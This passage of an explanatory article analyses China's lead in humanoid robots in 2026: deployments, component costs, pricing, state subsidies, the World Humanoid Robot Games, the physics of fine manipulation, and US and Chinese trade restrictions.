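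In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and public places, according to Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The largest known example is Chimelong Spaceship, an indoor theme park in Zhuhai where AgiBot robots perform acts that include a tea ceremony. More than 300 of them started regular service on the day the park reopened, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026), and Counterpoint expects about 1,000 by the end of the year.

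Galbot's robots work in shops and pharmacies. One of its executives told the Spanish newspaper El País that Galbot had put over 1,200 robots to work, some of them in roughly 200 shops spread over almost 50 cities in China. Counterpoint says the pharmacy work, with the delivery company Meituan, has moved from trials to routine operation. A pharmacy is a sensible place to start because the goods are mostly small, light boxes and each has an assigned place. The robot still has to find the right box and grip it, so this work resembles parts sequencing more than a tea ceremony does.

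Factories seem to pay more per humanoid than other buyers do. Manufacturing accounted for 17 percent of spending on humanoids in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, but its share of shipments had risen to only 13 percent by early 2026. Small Chinese humanoids are cheap, but full-size ones can be expensive. UBTech earned 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. That is about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) each, which includes services but is not far below the outside estimate of $136,000 for an Atlas.

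### Car parts, low prices and 200 competitors

A humanoid needs motors, batteries, power electronics, cameras and precise gears. Electric cars use most of the same parts, usually in larger sizes, and China builds more of them than the rest of the world combined. It also makes about 90% of the strong rare-earth magnets used in compact motors. A robot maker in Shenzhen or Shanghai can therefore find several experienced suppliers for most parts, often within a few hours' drive, and quickly test a changed part.

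Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that building a second-generation Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese parts and about $131,000 without them. Tesla has since redesigned the robot, and larger orders should lower both figures. But Tesla's promised price of $20,000 to $30,000 is below even the lower estimate, and would be very hard to reach without Chinese suppliers. Musk has said that nothing in Optimus comes from an existing supply chain, but Chinese companies could still make parts to Tesla's design.

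Low prices bring in buyers who could not justify a $100,000 robot. Unitree's list prices start at $4,900 for the R1 Air, $13,500 for the G1 and $29,900 for the full-size H2. According to its prospectus, the 5,215 humanoids it sold in 2025 averaged about 166,400 yuan ($24,000) each. That is well above the starting prices of the R1 Air and G1, presumably because laboratories pay extra for versions they can program. In January, Unitree announced a slightly higher figure of 5,500 deliveries, which may include some it had not yet recorded as sales.

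The average price has probably fallen since. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives Unitree's revenue as 1.817 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, including 665 million in the third quarter. That leaves 1.152 billion for the first half, when it shipped more than 7,000 humanoids. Even if all of that revenue had come from humanoids, each would have brought in less than 165,000 yuan, and the actual figure is lower because Unitree also sells a lot of robot dogs.

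Unitree still made a net profit of 387 million yuan in those nine months, about 21 percent of its revenue. Campbell reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accused the company of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" and threatening to bankrupt American competitors. The profit suggests that Unitree doesn't need to sell at a loss to undercut them, but it doesn't show how much of the profit or demand is due to the state.

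State support is substantial. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes humanoids, among other technologies, Fortune reports. In 2025 the government announced a fund meant to attract 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) over 20 years, according to *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026). That averages 50 billion yuan a year, but it includes private money and will be shared among robotics, AI and other high-tech start-ups. Local governments have also helped set up data-collection centers, which then buy robots. This support reduces the risk for young robot makers, but it also makes sales a less reliable sign of what customers want.

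Competition pushes prices down further. El País counts more than 200 humanoid makers in China, and many of them can buy similar parts from the same suppliers, so a company that charges much more than its competitors has to offer something they can't easily copy.

Car makers are joining them. XPeng plans to put its Iron robot to work in its stores in early 2027 and sell it to the public in the second quarter, for more than 300,000 yuan (about $44,000). Selling cars is an easier first job than building them, because a slow robot in a showroom doesn't hold up a production line. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, wants to sell humanoids through its dealers around the world. *China’s EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots* (Ren, 2026) quotes BYD's executive vice president, Stella Li, as expecting China to be the first market to commercialize humanoids fully,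 but she gave no date for mass production. Both companies already have the factories, suppliers and showrooms that a start-up would have to find or build. As of early December, neither sells a humanoid, so they account for little of China's present lead.

### Faster than Usain Bolt, but bad with beans

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from August 22 to 26, 2026, had 30 sports events and 21 events based on jobs in factories, hotels, homes and shops. Gil reports that 666 teams registered 2,056 robots, about four times as many as in 2025.

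Two Chinese humanoids have run 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Tien Kung Ultra, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, took 9.39 seconds, and Lightning, from the phone company Honor, took 9.47. Another Tien Kung Ultra ran 400 meters in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human world record. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Tien Kung Ultra also cleared 2.88 meters in the standing high jump.

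The robots did much worse at picking up beans with tweezers and opening jars, two of the eight events that tested their hands. The organizers seem to have expected this, since they required robots to run, dance and play soccer autonomously but let teams use teleoperation in the job-based events for half the credit.

Running is easier for a robot to learn because each stride repeats nearly the same movement. The track is flat and hard, and the robot touches nothing else. That makes running well suited to practice in simulation.

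The required precision is very different too. If a joint is slightly off, the error at the end of the limb is

sideways error = limb length × joint error (in radians)

An error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder moves the hand of a 0.7-meter arm by 1.2 millimeters. Suppose that the robot is holding narrow tweezers and the bean is round, hard and 8 millimeters wide. If the tips close on a line that misses its center, they push partly sideways, and the bean shoots out once friction can no longer hold it. The largest miss that still works is

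largest miss = bean radius × sin(arctan(friction))

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, this is 4 × 0.29, or just under 1.2 millimeters, so an error of 0.1 degrees in a single joint is enough to lose the bean. A runner whose foot lands 2 centimeters from the ideal spot has made a hip error of about 1.3 degrees, 13 times as large, and can usually correct it in the next stride.

Cameras can help the robot adjust its aim, but the hand and the tweezers may block the view when the robot most needs it. To open a jar, the robot has to hold the glass with one hand while the other twists the lid, and the resistance drops suddenly when the lid comes loose. If the robot keeps twisting just as hard, it may throw the lid or spill the contents. Simulated practice also helps less with these tasks than with running.

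The records are good evidence of powerful motors, light bodies and fast balance control. A phone maker's robot also beat Bolt's time, which suggests that several Chinese companies can build robots like this. Boston Dynamics can no longer assume that its robots move better than everyone else's. But a robot needs only one good run to set a record. Another robot left the 400-meter track on a stretcher after a crash, and one that was training for the games could not stop in time, hit a safety cushion and broke at the waist. A factory would care more about how often robots fail like this than about their fastest time.

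### Does selling more robots make them better?

AgiBot defends its lead by arguing that making robots in large numbers is a skill of its own. The company told the Global Times that a working prototype, a product fit for mass production, and a system of suppliers, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". Boston Dynamics' output of four Atlases a month and the misaligned parts on Tesla's line both support this.

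Volume should also have made AgiBot's robots much cheaper to build. Going from 50 robots to 20,000 takes about 8.6 doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 14 percent, the rate Atlas would need to reach its cost target, the 20,000th robot would cost 73 percent less than the 50th. AgiBot's real saving is probably smaller, because it split those 20,000 among several models that each have some parts of their own. Still, a competitor can't quickly gain this advantage by hiring better researchers.

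The benefit for the robots' AI is less certain. A thousand robots performing at a theme park produce a lot of data about crowds, falls and worn joints, but very little about sorting car parts. Robots in pharmacies and factories produce more useful recordings. Counterpoint describes shops as important places to train robots, and the data centers that buy humanoids exist to train them. If humanoids mainly lack training data, even these sales bring them closer to useful work. But a maker benefits only if its customers share the recordings and somebody corrects the robots' mistakes.

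Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, does not think his company's sales have solved the problem. He told Campbell that the "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids could be two to ten years away. He defines it as the point when a robot can carry out 80 percent of spoken requests in a mostly unfamiliar place, and thinks large-scale commercial use can begin gradually after that. Unitree was about a month away from its stock market listing, so he had an incentive to give an earlier date. An 80 percent success rate would be far too low for a production line, though a factory robot could be trained for one job in one familiar place.

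Sales for display are also weak evidence of how well humanoids would do factory work. A robot that entertains theme park visitors well may earn back its price without being faster or more accurate than a worker. Part of the appeal is that the robots are new, so demand could fall once visitors have seen enough of them.

In November 2025 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoids. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that more than 150 companies were making them and that a flood of very similar products could crowd out research. The warning is more credible because it came from a government that promotes the industry.

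Sales have more than doubled since then, so no bubble in demand has burst yet, but investors have become more cautious. Modern Robotics cites figures from the Chinese business magazine Caixin showing that investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October. Leju suspended its stock market listing in September. Unitree listed in Shanghai on August 19 at 150.80 yuan a share. The price reached 1,100 yuan that day, fell to 405 by mid-October and was back up to 746 on December 1. Its business cannot have changed nearly that much in under four months. The research firm GGII expects at least 15 percent of the 200 Chinese humanoid makers, or about 30, to fail or be bought within three years. Many growing industries lose more companies than that, and the survivors may be stronger for it.

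The weakness in the skeptics' argument is that a small share of a large number can still be a lot of robots. AgiBot's president for Europe and the Americas says that more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories. That is only 5 percent of the robots it has built, but no Atlas does regular factory work. In December 2025, AgiBot's wheeled G2 began practicing loading and unloading in trials at Hprose's plant in Nanchang, and it later joined a testing process on the actual production line. Hprose received another G2 in June. A customer taking more robots after trying one is among the better signs that they are useful, although the price and terms would matter.

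AgiBot has not shown how much labor its 1,000 factory robots save. Some may work full shifts alone, while others may be in trials with an engineer beside them. Chinese makers have clearly placed more robots in factories than their rivals, and they probably have more experience of what goes wrong there. It is still unknown whether their robots do the work better than Atlas or Apollo 2, because nobody has tested them on the same job.

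### American bans and Chinese export licenses

The United States has begun to close its market. On June 3, 2026, three members of Congress introduced the Guard Act, which would ban Chinese robots that the government considers a threat to national security. In July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices with radio transmitters for sale, moved to ban imports of foreign-made humanoids and other advanced robots. Gil reports that its reasons were cybersecurity and dependence on foreign suppliers. The cybersecurity concern is reasonable because humanoids with cameras and internet connections move through laboratories and factories, but a robot from a friendly country can have the same security flaws.

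Chinese makers would lose some sales under a complete ban, but it wouldn't threaten their lead. CNMRA estimates that they sold about 30 percent of their humanoids abroad in 2025 and that 30 percent of those went to North America, which makes 9 percent of their total sales. Unitree sold 39 percent of its humanoids abroad and AgiBot 50 percent. If the same share of their exports went to North America, they would lose about 12 and 15 percent of their sales, respectively. AgiBot has other markets, including Japan, where the property company Mitsubishi Estate has put AgiBot humanoids to work at its Tokyo headquarters.

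American laboratories might suffer more. Many of them use the G1 because it costs less than anything comparable, and much of the published research on robot learning depends on it. Nvidia would also lose customers, because the version of the H2 that Unitree sells to research institutions contains Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer. Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics would face less competition at home, but none of them sells universities a robot for $13,500.

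China is adding restrictions of its own. From December 29, 2026, exporters will need a license for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software. The effect will depend on how many licenses the government grants. Slow approvals would hurt Chinese makers' foreign sales and could delay Western makers that buy Chinese joints. Switching to other suppliers would be very expensive if Morgan Stanley's estimate is roughly right.
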